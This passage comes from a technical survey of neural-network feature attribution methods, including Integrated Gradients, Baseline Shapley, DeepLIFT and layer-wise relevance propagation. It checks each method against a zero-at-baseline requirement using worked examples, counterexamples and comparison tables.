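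*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent uniqueness theorem about how to divide the change in output along a given path. Under its axioms, the usual path integral is the only way to do this. The conjecture instead concerns whether a method that satisfies the four axioms must be based on paths at all.

Their theorem also does not cover loops like the one around the square. It assumes that for any model and any feature, there is another model in which that feature makes the same contributions at each moment along the path and the other features make none. On the loop, the first feature's contributions add up to −1. A model with only those contributions would need two different outputs for the same input, one at the start of the loop and one at the end.

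For smooth models, a counterexample to the conjecture needs only two features. Let m be the mixed second derivative of F at (0, 0), which measures how the effect of one feature changes with the other, and define

A1 = IG1 + m and A2 = IG2 − m

where IG1 and IG2 are the Integrated Gradients scores. The two extra terms cancel, so completeness holds. Linearity and implementation invariance hold because m is a linear function of F and does not depend on the code. If the model ignores either feature, m is zero, so dummy holds as well.

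No average over paths of bounded length can reproduce these scores. Along a path of length L, the first feature's score cannot exceed L times the largest value of |∂F/∂x1|. For the model F = sin(kx1)sin(kx2)/k, that derivative is cos(kx1)sin(kx2), which stays between −1 and 1 for every k, so averaging over such paths gives a score between −L and L. But m equals k for this model and can be arbitrarily large, while IG1 stays bounded.

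This is because approximating m takes many trips around a small square. If its sides have length h, 1/h² trips give approximately m, but their total length is 4/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. This answers the question only for models that have the second derivative. A ReLU network can have a kink at (0, 0), where m does not exist.

The new rule also violates the zero-at-baseline requirement. For F = x1x2, it gives attributions of 1 and −1 when the explicand equals the baseline. Banning paths that double back is therefore not enough to make the four axioms imply the requirement, because methods of this kind don't use paths.

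### Where the characterizations of Integrated Gradients get their zeros

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterize Integrated Gradients in four ways. None of the four lists the whole-vector requirement as a separate axiom, so in each the requirement must follow from the other assumptions.

| Class of methods | Axioms | Source of the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | The path, on which an unchanged feature stays still |
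| Baseline attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Non-decreasing positivity |
| Baseline attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Part ii of symmetric monotonicity |
| Baseline attribution methods | A fixed rule for monomials, continuity for Taylor approximations | The rule for monomials |

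In the characterization that uses proportionality, the proportionality axiom does not generally help derive the zero-at-baseline requirement, because it applies only when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features.

Symmetric monotonicity extends part i of the monotonicity axiom to pairs of features, so that it also compares feature j's score per unit of change under one model with feature i's under another. Part ii stays the same, so an unchanged feature still scores zero. For networks with kinks, either non-decreasing positivity is added or part i is restated without derivatives.

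Completeness, dummy and part i make a feature's score approach zero as its value approaches the baseline value, but they do not determine the score at the baseline value itself. The method that uses the loop at (0, 0) and the straight line everywhere else satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and part i, which never applies when no feature has changed. Its scores approach zero as the explicand approaches the baseline, but they are −1 and +1 at the baseline. Without part ii, this would be a second method satisfying the axioms, and the characterization would be false. Requiring scores to change continuously with the explicand could replace part ii, because the limit would then determine the scores at the baseline.

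The monomial rule applies to products of powers of the features' differences from the baseline, and divides the value of each product among its features in proportion to their exponents. For (x1 − x1')¹⁰⁰(x2 − x2'), the first feature receives 100/101 of the total. If a feature has not changed from its baseline value, every monomial that contains it equals zero, and it receives no share of the others. The feature therefore scores zero for each Taylor polynomial, which is a sum of such terms. By the continuity axiom, its score for the model is the limit of these scores, so it is also zero.

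Such details are easy to miss in a survey's list of axioms. Sarpong and Commey report that Sensitivity(a), dummy, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and symmetry single out Integrated Gradients "within the attribution classes considered in the cited papers". The qualification is needed because the method with a loop only at (0, 1) also satisfies all six axioms, including Sensitivity(a), which concerns only inputs that differ from the baseline.

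Restricting the class to monotone path methods removes the loop, but other methods remain. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a monotone path that is straight when the features change by equal amounts and curved otherwise. It satisfies symmetry, so their characterization adds affine scale invariance. The three characterizations that cover baseline attribution methods in general assume no path and derive the straight line from the axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the assumptions when they write that every characterization fixes the path in advance.

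### Monotone features

Which version of the requirement is used matters when a model's output never falls as a certain feature rises. With only the whole-vector requirement, the demand property (raising such a feature never lowers its score) does not imply the average property (its score is not negative when its value is at or above the baseline).

The implication still fails if scores must also vary continuously with the explicand. The rule A1 = −|x2 − x2'| and A2 = −|x1 − x1'| is continuous, gives zero scores when the explicand equals the baseline, and has the demand property because raising a feature never changes its own score. But with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (3, 2), the scores are −2 and −3.

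One might object that this rule ignores the model and violates completeness. A path method on the unit square avoids that objection. Starting from the baseline, it moves the first feature to 1, then the second feature to its explicand value, and finally the first feature back to its explicand value. The scores are

A1 = F(1, x2') − F(x1', x2') + F(x1, x2) − F(1, x2)

A2 = F(1, x2) − F(1, x2')

In the formula for A1, only F(x1, x2) depends on the explicand's first feature. If the output never falls as that feature rises, raising it cannot lower A1. The same reasoning applies to the second feature and A2, so the demand property holds for both. When the explicand and baseline are the same, the path goes out and returns along the same line, so the scores are zero. The method is a path method, so it also satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

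The average property still fails. For F = x1x2, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (0.5, 1), the first feature gets a score of −0.5 and the second gets 1, although raising the first feature never lowers the output. If the explicand is (0, 1), the first feature gets a score of −1 even though it equals its baseline value.

The feature-wise requirement restores the implication, because a monotone feature's score is then zero at its baseline value and cannot fall from there. The requirement is also necessary if completeness, linearity and dummy hold and the model has bounded partial derivatives. Suppose feature i is at its baseline value, and add a large enough multiple of xi to F that the output rises with xi. Completeness and dummy give the added term a score of zero. By linearity, the average property then makes the score under F at least zero, and the same argument for −F makes it at most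 zero. A method that satisfies these three axioms and the demand property therefore has the average property exactly when it meets the feature-wise requirement.

*Why Groups Matter* (2024) extends the demand property to groups of features, such as several counts of late payments in a credit record, so that raising one monotone feature must not lower its group's score. If every feature in the group is monotone, the argument for non-negative scores starts from an explicand with the whole group at its baseline values, and it works only if the group scores zero there. For a group of one feature, this is the feature-wise requirement, and if a single group contains every feature, completeness already implies it.

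## Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley tested against the requirement

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the explicand and the baseline, so both meet the feature-wise zero requirement and therefore the whole-vector one. Their scores can differ widely for features whose values differ. Some methods that replace the straight line of Integrated Gradients with another path also give unchanged features a score of zero, but others do not.

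### The two formulas

The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is

IGi(x, x', F) = (xi − xi') · ∫ ∂F/∂xi(x' + t(x − x')) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The integral is the average of the feature's partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the explicand (t = 1). The formula multiplies this average by the feature's change, xi − xi', so the score is zero if the feature has not changed.

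This argument has a gap when the line runs along a kink, as it can for max(x1, x2), because the formula then multiplies zero by an undefined derivative. A careful definition either sets the score to zero in this case or leaves it undefined. Software usually assigns a finite derivative at a kink, so in practice it returns zero.

Baseline Shapley uses no derivatives. It starts with every feature at its baseline value and switches the features to their explicand values one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets the change in output that its own switch causes, and its score is the average of these changes over all possible orders. As a formula,

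BSi(x, x', F) = Σ w(S) · [F(S and i switched) − F(S switched)], summed over all sets S of features that exclude i

with w(S) = |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. If xi = xi', switching feature i leaves the input as it was, so every difference in the sum is zero. Kinks make no difference here.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using these zeros for features a person cannot change. For example, a rejected loan applicant can finish a high school diploma but cannot become younger. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero, and the other features' scores account for the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline.

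Both results also follow from the earlier point about averages over monotone paths, because an unchanged feature, one with the same value in the baseline and the explicand, stays constant along every such path. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) draw this for two features in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, with the baseline and explicand at opposite corners of a rectangle. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, while Baseline Shapley averages over the two paths along the edges. When one feature is unchanged, the rectangle collapses to a line segment and all three paths coincide.

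*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) describes methods between these two. They put the features in a random order, split the order into groups, and move each group in turn along a straight line while the others stay fixed. With one feature per group this is Baseline Shapley, and with all features in one group it is Integrated Gradients. All versions use monotone paths and therefore meet the feature-wise requirement.

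To save time, Schut and colleagues estimate the scores from a few random orders and a few random points on each line. The estimates may not add up to F(x) − F(x'). An unchanged feature still scores exactly zero with any sample size, because the estimate multiplies each derivative by the distance the feature moves, so correct zeros don't show that the sample was large enough.

### The cube, from three baselines

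For F = (x1 + x2)³, explicand (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the points on the straight line from baseline to explicand are (5t, t). Both partial derivatives there are 3(6t)² = 108t², which averages 36 over the line. Multiplying this average by the changes in x1 and x2, 5 and 1, gives Integrated Gradients scores of 180 and 36.

Baseline Shapley needs the output at the four corners of the rectangle.

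| Order of switching | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 125 − 0 = 125 | 216 − 125 = 91 |
| Second, then first | 216 − 1 = 215 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 170 | 46 |

The methods differ only in how they divide the 90 units from the two mixed terms. Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to its exponents, so the first feature gets 50 of the 75 units from 3x1²x2 and 5 of the 15 from 3x1x2². Baseline Shapley divides each term equally between the two features, so the first feature gets 37.5 and 7.5.

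Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to get from Baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating each step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, and adding up each feature's shares. In this example, the first feature's score is 180 − 10/m. This equals the Baseline Shapley score of 170 when m is 1, rises to 175 when m is 2, and approaches the Integrated Gradients score of 180 as m increases.

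With baseline (5, 0), the first feature has not changed and scores zero under both methods. For the second feature, Integrated Gradients averages 3(5 + t)² over t from 0 to 1, which gives 91. Baseline Shapley also gives 91, because switching the first feature has no effect, so the order does not matter. With baseline (5, 1), nothing has changed and all the scores are zero.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
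|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| (5, 0) | 0 and 91 | 0 and 91 |
| (5, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When at most one feature has changed, as in the last two rows, completeness and the feature-wise requirement determine every score, so any two methods that satisfy both must agree. The agreement in those rows is therefore not evidence of how the methods behave in general.

### How far apart the scores can be

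Feng and colleagues identify two kinds of model for which the methods agree from every baseline: additive models and products of different features, such as x1x2x3. Because both methods are linear, they also agree on weighted sums of these models. This agreement fails when a product contains a power. For F = x1x2², with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, but Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2.

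That last example also depends on how someone recorded the data. Suppose F is the volume of a box with height x1 and a square base of side x2. If the data contain the area of the base instead of its side, the model becomes the product of the two features, and Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 to each. The attributions change for the same box because Integrated Gradients follows a straight line between the baseline and the input, and a line that is straight in height and side is curved in height and area. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature in both cases because it uses only their baseline and input values. Schut and colleagues point out that its counterpart in cost sharing has this property in general, where it is called ordinality.

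Feng and colleagues also measured the differences between the two methods on simulated tabular data. They fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 records from an additive formula with five features. The methods agree exactly on the true formula but differed slightly on the fitted networks, which are only approximately additive. In a second simulation, with eight features and several interactions, the differences were larger for some features, mostly because the methods already disagree on the true formula. Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice between the methods can be based on convenience.

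Integrated Gradients came less close to Baseline Shapley in a test on images. Schut and colleagues compared the two methods on 40 small pictures of clothing, using 10,000 random orders to approximate Baseline Shapley. They measured error as the squared difference from the Baseline Shapley scores, divided by the sum of the squares of those scores. Integrated Gradients, which they estimated by sampling, had an error above 1.1, while a map with zero for every pixel would have an error of 1. Feng and colleagues' advice may hold for tables with a few features, but it does not apply to image networks.

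### The smaller of two numbers

Let F = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (5, 1). On the straight line from the baseline to the explicand, x2 is smaller than x1 everywhere after the start, so raising x2 slightly raises the output and raising x1 does nothing. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x2 a score of 1 and x1 a score of 0, even though x1 went from 0 to 5. The requirement gives a zero score to every feature that stays at its baseline value, but a feature that changed can also score zero.

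Under Baseline Shapley, the feature that switches first has no effect, because the other feature is still 0 and keeps the minimum at 0. The second switch raises the output to 1. Each feature switches second in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper, dated February 10, 2020, instead gives Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example. They explain the signs by saying that the first feature pushes the minimum up and the second pushes it down. These scores are wrong under the paper's own definition. They also conflict with non-decreasing positivity, which Schut and colleagues prove for Baseline Shapley. The minimum never falls as either feature rises, so neither score can be negative. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given the correct scores for a similar case in 2017, with 1/2 for each feature at explicand (1, 3).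 It is worth checking the figures in the conference version, published in July 2020, before quoting the example from it.

The wrong figures probably come from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to its baseline value of 0. The minimum is then 5 with only the first feature present and 1 with only the second. If the first feature is added first, it gets 5 and the second gets −4. If the second is added first, it gets 1 and the first gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for the first feature and −1.5 for the second.

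The faulty calculation satisfies completeness, because 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the whole-vector requirement, because it gives zeros when both inputs are (0, 0). But it fails the feature-wise requirement. With explicand (5, 0), it attributes 2.5 to the first feature and −2.5 to the second, which has not changed.

### When a feature rises but its score falls

Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, but Integrated Gradients does not. This property requires that raising a monotone feature never lowers its score.

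Chen illustrates this with an example from Friedman and Moulin, F = x1x2/(x1 + x2), with F set to 0 at the baseline (0, 0). This is the formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel, which rises with either resistance. The first feature's scores are

IG1 = x1x2²/(x1 + x2)² and BS1 = x1x2/(2(x1 + x2))

Keep x2 at 1 and raise x1 from 1 to 3.

| Explicand | Output | IG, first feature | IG, second feature | Baseline Shapley, each feature |
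|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (3, 1) | 3/4 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 3/8 |

Only the first feature changes between the rows, and the output rises, yet that feature's Integrated Gradients score falls from 1/4 to 3/16. This happens because moving the explicand from (1, 1) to (3, 1) changes the line along which the gradients are integrated. The partial derivative for x1 is 1/4 everywhere on the old line but 1/16 everywhere on the new one, so the score is 3 × 1/16 instead of 1 × 1/4. As x1 keeps growing, its score approaches zero while the output approaches 1.

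The paths of Baseline Shapley run along the edges of the rectangle. When x1 rises from 1 to 3, the edge along x1 gets longer. The original part of that edge contributes the same amount as before, and for a model whose output rises with x1, the added part cannot contribute a negative amount.

The effect also occurs in finance. Chen and Gao consider a zero-coupon bond, which pays a fixed amount at a future date and nothing before then. A higher interest rate always lowers its price today. They treat the interest rate and the amount as features with a baseline of zero. For a bond that pays $100 in 20 years, Integrated Gradients gives the interest rate a score of about −$29.70 at a rate of 10 percent but only −$22.71 at 20 percent, although the price falls from $13.53 to $1.83. The Baseline Shapley score correctly becomes more negative, going from −$43.23 to −$49.08.

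Chen and Gao also prove that Integrated Gradients behaves properly when the output rises with a feature at a rate that never slows down. A higher explicand value then makes the slope at least as steep at every matching point on the line and increases the distance it is multiplied by, so the feature's attribution does not fall. The price of a call option (a right to buy a stock at a set price) rises with the stock price in this way under the standard pricing formula.

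How much the failure matters depends on the user's question. Chen argues that a user who wants to know the effect of one more missed payment can use the borrower's earlier record as the baseline. Integrated Gradients then gives a score of zero to features that did not change, and a score of at least zero to the extra missed payment if the model's estimate of default risk never falls as missed payments increase.

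Baseline Shapley's guarantee is also limited to monotone models. In one of Chen's tests, on an ordinary neural network for credit risk, a borrower's count of payments 30 to 59 days late went from one to two. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015 when it should have risen, but the Baseline Shapley score for those payments rose, so a sensible change in the score did not mean that the model was behaving correctly.

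Chen gives another example that favours Integrated Gradients. Suppose a credit model estimates risk as F = log(1 + 10x1 + 9x2), where x1 counts payments more than two months late and x2 counts those between one and two months late. The longer delay always adds more risk. For a borrower with x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, compared with a baseline of zero for both, the scores are as follows.

| | Longer delays, total | Longer delays, per payment | Shorter delay |
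|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 0.67 | 1.25 |

Under Baseline Shapley, a shorter delay appears nearly twice as serious as a longer one because the logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. When the single shorter delay switches first, its increase falls on the steep part, whereas the increase for the four longer delays is spread over a range that is mostly flat. On the straight line used by Integrated Gradients, both kinds increase together, so their scores per payment keep the model's ratio of 10 to 9.

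### Cost, mixed inputs and gradients

Exact Baseline Shapley needs the model's output at up to 2ⁿ inputs for n features. A credit model with nine features needs at most 512, but an image has too many features for exact computation, so one has to sample orders in which to switch features from their baseline values to their actual values. Each order takes about n calls to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 image, which needs 10,000 calls per order, whereas they find that 20 to 300 gradient calls are usually enough for Integrated Gradients.

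Schut and colleagues timed this on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with about 150,000 features per image. One order took 696 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for one gradient. Their grouped method with eight groups took 0.23 seconds per order, and on the small clothing images its results came very close to Baseline Shapley after many orders. Computation time is therefore a weaker argument against Baseline Shapley than it was in 2017, at least for users who accept an approximation.

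Baseline Shapley also evaluates inputs that combine values from the explicand with values from the baseline, and some of these combinations may be unlike anything in the training data. Chen and Gao give an example from the 2008 financial crisis. On August 1, the S&P 500 index was at about 1,270 and volatility, a measure of how sharply prices are expected to swing, was about 0.23. By November 21, the index had fallen to 756 and volatility had risen to 0.81. To explain the change in an option's price, Baseline Shapley uses the model's price for an index of 1,270 with volatility of 0.81, and for 756 with 0.23. Neither combination had occurred in the market, so the model had to extrapolate. The straight line that Integrated Gradients follows between the two dates stays closer to the recorded data.

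But a straight line can also pass through inputs that never occur. A line from no late payments to three passes through 1.5 late payments, and Chen notes that a network's output there has no practical use. For an image with a black baseline, the points on the line are dimmer copies of the image, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic than an image with some pixels blacked out.

Integrated Gradients requires gradients, which rules it out for many models of tabular data. The output of a model built from decision trees is flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain thresholds. Its partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so a naive calculation would give every feature a score of zero. Those scores pass the zero-at-baseline test, and only a completeness check would reveal the problem. Baseline Shapley requires only the model's outputs, so Feng and colleagues recommend it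 as the more generally applicable method.

### Variants that change the path

Integrated Gradients often produces noisy-looking maps for images, and several variants try to reduce the noise by integrating along a different path. The path determines whether features at their baseline value still get zero attribution. In some variants, the user can no longer choose the baseline freely.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduces a path that adapts to the model. At each step, the method moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives at the current point closer to their explicand values, to avoid regions where the gradient changes sharply for reasons unrelated to the explicand. The path starts at the user's chosen baseline, and each feature either stays still or moves towards its explicand value, so the path is monotone. Both versions of the requirement therefore apply as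 written, and the method meets both. It is slower for a single explicand because each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

The method loses linearity, however, because different models get different paths. Take baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), and move one feature at a time:

- For x1x2 + 10x1, the second feature moves first, and the scores are 11 and 0. The term 10x1 alone scores 10 and 0, so linearity would require scores of 1 and 0 for x1x2.
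- For x1x2 + 10x2, the first feature moves first, and the scores are 0 and 11. By the same reasoning, x1x2 would have to score 0 and 1.

They cannot both be true, so a proof that derives the zeros from linearity does not apply to this method. The direct argument from the monotone path still applies.

The requirement needs a different reading for Blur Integrated Gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), because the baseline is computed from the explicand and cannot be set independently. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) explains that Integrated Gradients scales the intensity of the image, while the blur version starts from a heavily blurred copy of the explicand and gradually sharpens it. The user chooses the maximum blur, which should be large enough to leave no information in the image.

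For this method, the whole-vector requirement should be that the scores are zero for any image that blurring leaves unchanged. A uniformly grey image, for example, gets zero scores because every point on the path is the same image. This depends on the code handling the borders properly, since blurring darkens the edges of a grey image if the code treats everything outside the picture as black. Using the blurred baseline as a new explicand is not a valid test, because the method would compare it with an even blurrier image, and the scores could be nonzero even if the code is correct.

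The feature-wise version fails because a pixel can brighten during blurring and then return to its original value. Suppose the brightness at position s along a strip is 0.5 + 0.2cos(s) − 0.2cos(2s). Gaussian blur multiplies the first cosine by u and the second by u⁴, where u is 1 for the sharp strip and falls towards 0 as the blur increases. In the limit, the brightness is 0.5 everywhere. The two positions used below behave as follows.

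| Position | Sharp strip | During blurring | Full blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2(u − u⁴), at most about 0.59 | 0.5 |
| s = π | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.2(u + u⁴) | 0.5 |

If the model multiplies these two brightness values, the first position scores 0.024 and the second −0.224. The scores sum to −0.2, as completeness requires. But the first position has the same brightness in the explicand and the baseline, so it should score zero under the feature-wise rule. This method therefore doesn't guarantee a zero score for a feature that is unchanged from the baseline.

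Another variant, Adversarial Integration, takes its path from the search for an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gives a different answer. Schut and colleagues describe it as averaging the results over several such paths. The model must classify the far end of each path differently from the explicand, so the two always differ and the whole-vector requirement never applies. The feature-wise version can still apply to single pixels, but it is guaranteed to hold only if the search never moves a pixel away from its starting value and back.

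## Gradient, propagation and perturbation methods tested against the requirement

Besides the methods that integrate along a path or average over feature orders, many common attribution methods use the gradient at the explicand, propagate scores backwards through a network, or change the input and record how the output changes. The plain gradient has no baseline and fails the zero-at-baseline requirement. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation behave roughly as if the baseline were zero, so they are only sure to meet the requirement when it is. DeepLIFT and single-feature replacement meet it for any baseline.

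### Gradients

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives at the explicand. For F = (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), both are 3 × 6² = 108. The calculation does not use the baseline, so the scores are (108, 108) even when the baseline is also (5, 1) and the scores should be (0, 0). They happen to add up to the model's output, 216, but at (2, 0) they add up to 24 and the output is 8.

Subtracting the gradient at the baseline satisfies only the whole-vector version of the requirement, in which attributions must be zero when the entire input equals the baseline. At the baseline (5, 0), both partial derivatives are 75. Subtracting them leaves each feature with an attribution of 33, even though the first feature has not changed from its baseline value.

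Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, which gives (540, 108). A feature with value zero therefore scores zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. It meets both versions of the requirement for that baseline, but it still returns (540, 108) when the baseline is (5, 1).

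The two scores add up to 648, three times the change in output from zero. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient times input as single-step Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. That step uses the slope at the explicand, which is 108, while the average slope along the line is 36.

Gradient times input also satisfies completeness for some nonlinear models, so their claim that it does so only for linear models is too strict. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants added to the weighted sums), doubling every input doubles the output. For a function that scales in this way, the gradient times input attributions add up to F(x), and F(0) is zero, so completeness holds relative to a baseline of zero.

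Replacing the input with its difference from a chosen baseline makes the method meet the requirement for every baseline. The scores are (540, 108) for baseline (0, 0), (0, 108) for (5, 0) and (0, 0) for (5, 1). They also meet the feature-wise version of the requirement, but the scores for baseline (5, 0) sum to 108, while the output changes by 91 from that baseline.

A gradient can still be useful for a question that doesn't involve a baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000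 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. (The paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 is right.) Working out how much each investment contributed requires a baseline, which here is no investment.

### Replacing one feature at a time

A simple perturbation method sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records how far the output falls:

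Ai = F(x) − F(x with xi replaced by xi')

If the feature already has its baseline value, replacing it changes nothing, so the score is zero. The method therefore meets the feature-wise requirement for any baseline and any model. Ancona and colleagues use it with a baseline of zero and call it Occlusion-1.

With the baseline (0, 0), the running example gives 216 − 1 = 215 for the first feature and 216 − 125 = 91 for the second. These add up to 306, which is 90 too many, because both scores include the 90 from the mixed terms. With the baseline (5, 0), the scores are 0 and 91, which add up correctly because only one feature differs from the baseline.

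The total can also be too small. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), whose output rises with x1 + x2 until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. With baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), the output goes from 0 to 1. Setting either feature alone back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero. The gradient at (1, 1) is also zero, so multiplying it by the input or by the difference from the baseline still gives zero.

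For images, the method often covers a patch with grey. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that gives every pixel in the patch the patch's full score. A pixel that was already grey then gets a nonzero score if covering its neighbours changes the output. The whole-vector requirement still holds, but the feature-wise one holds only if the patches count as the features. Treating both features of the cube as one patch, with baseline (5, 0), would give each a score of 91.

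### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT first runs the explicand and the reference input, which is its baseline, through the network and records the value of every neuron. It then works backwards from the difference in output, using a multiplier at each step, which is the contribution per unit of difference:

- Where a neuron adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier for each input is its weight. The bias cancels because it is the same in both runs.
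- Where a neuron applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the multiplier is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule.

The method multiplies these numbers along each route from a feature to the output and adds the products. The feature's score is the resulting multiplier times xi − xi', so an unchanged feature scores zero. When a neuron's input barely differs from its reference value, the Rescale rule would divide by a number close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the gradient instead. Unchanged features still score zero, because the last step multiplies a finite number by zero.

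In the cube example, the network first computes s = x1 + x2 and then s³. From the baseline (0, 0), s goes from 0 to 6 and the output from 0 to 216, so the DeepLIFT multiplier is 36 and the scores are 180 and 36. From (5, 0), the multiplier is 91 and the scores are 0 and 91. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, and Deng and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general for a single layer. In the flat network, DeepLIFT gives each feature 0.5, while the gradient and single-feature replacement give each feature 0.

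DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. A single ReLU unit with a bias of −10 outputs 0 until its input x reaches 10, and then the output rises one for one with x. Gradient times input assigns the feature 0 just below x = 10 but 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is 0.1. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns 0.1 at that point.

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT satisfies completeness and Lundberg and Lee's missingness. But completeness can fail when a network multiplies signals together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), using the ordinary gradient at the multiplication. With baseline (0, 0) and explicand (3, 2), the output goes from 0 to 4, but each feature scores 4, so the total is 8. Features that equal their baseline values still score zero. In their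 experiments on image and text networks, DeepLIFT's results were close to those of Integrated Gradients except in a recurrent text network with such gates.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output F(x), not from a difference between outputs, and passes this amount backwards as "relevance". At each neuron j, the basic rule divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to xi·wij, where xi is the input's value and wij is its weight. Among the variants of this rule, the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent division by zero, the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.

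Under all of these rules, an input feature with value zero receives no relevance, as long as the denominators are not zero, because its contribution to each neuron includes the factor xi. A rule that distributed relevance according to the weights alone could give such a feature a nonzero score, so someone who mixes rules should check the one used for the input layer.

Biases complicate this because they also contribute to a neuron's value. Suppose the model is F = x1 + 2 and the explicand is x1 = 3, with output 5. There are two conventions:

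- If the denominator includes the bias, the feature gets 3/5 of the relevance, which is 3, and the bias keeps 2. This matches F(3) − F(0).
- If the denominator leaves the bias out, the feature gets all 5. At x1 = 0.001 it still gets 2.001, although the feature has barely moved from zero.

The second convention preserves the total from layer to layer, which is called conservation. At an all-zero input, conservation requires the scores to add up to F(0), while the zero requirement needs every score to be zero, so both can hold only if F(0) = 0. Sarpong and Commey infer completeness from conservation, but they define completeness as the scores adding up to F(x) − F(x'), so the inference also requires F(x') = 0.

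Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's ε-rule, with the bias in the denominator and a negligible ε, amounts to gradient times input, except that f(z)/z replaces the derivative f'(z) at each activation function f with input z. DeepLIFT instead uses the slope between the reference value z̄ and the actual value, (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄). LRP therefore sets the reference to zero at every neuron, not only at the input. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline computes the hidden neurons' reference values by passing the zero input through the network, so biases can make them nonzero.

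The two methods agree when the network has no biases and its activation functions satisfy f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. The sigmoid function does not, since its value at 0 is 0.5. For a model consisting of one sigmoid applied to x1, the ε-rule gives a score of about 0.5 at x1 = 0.001, although the output is only 0.00025 above its value at zero. The score is zero at exactly x1 = 0, so the method passes the test at its implied baseline but gives a misleading score right next to it. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid activations.

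For ReLU, f(z)/z equals f'(z), so the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey also require the network to have no biases, which is unnecessary when the ε-rule's denominator includes them. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, states the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. For example, a piecewise linear activation that levels off at 1 has f(2)/2 = 0.5 but a slope of zero at z = 2.

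### Two networks for one function

DeepLIFT and LRP work on a network's internal steps, so their scores can depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

Network 1: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Network 2: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They differ internally when x1 is below 1, but both then output zero, so they compute the same function. With baseline (0, 0) and explicand (3, 1), the output goes from 0 to 1.

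| Method | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, bias outside the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

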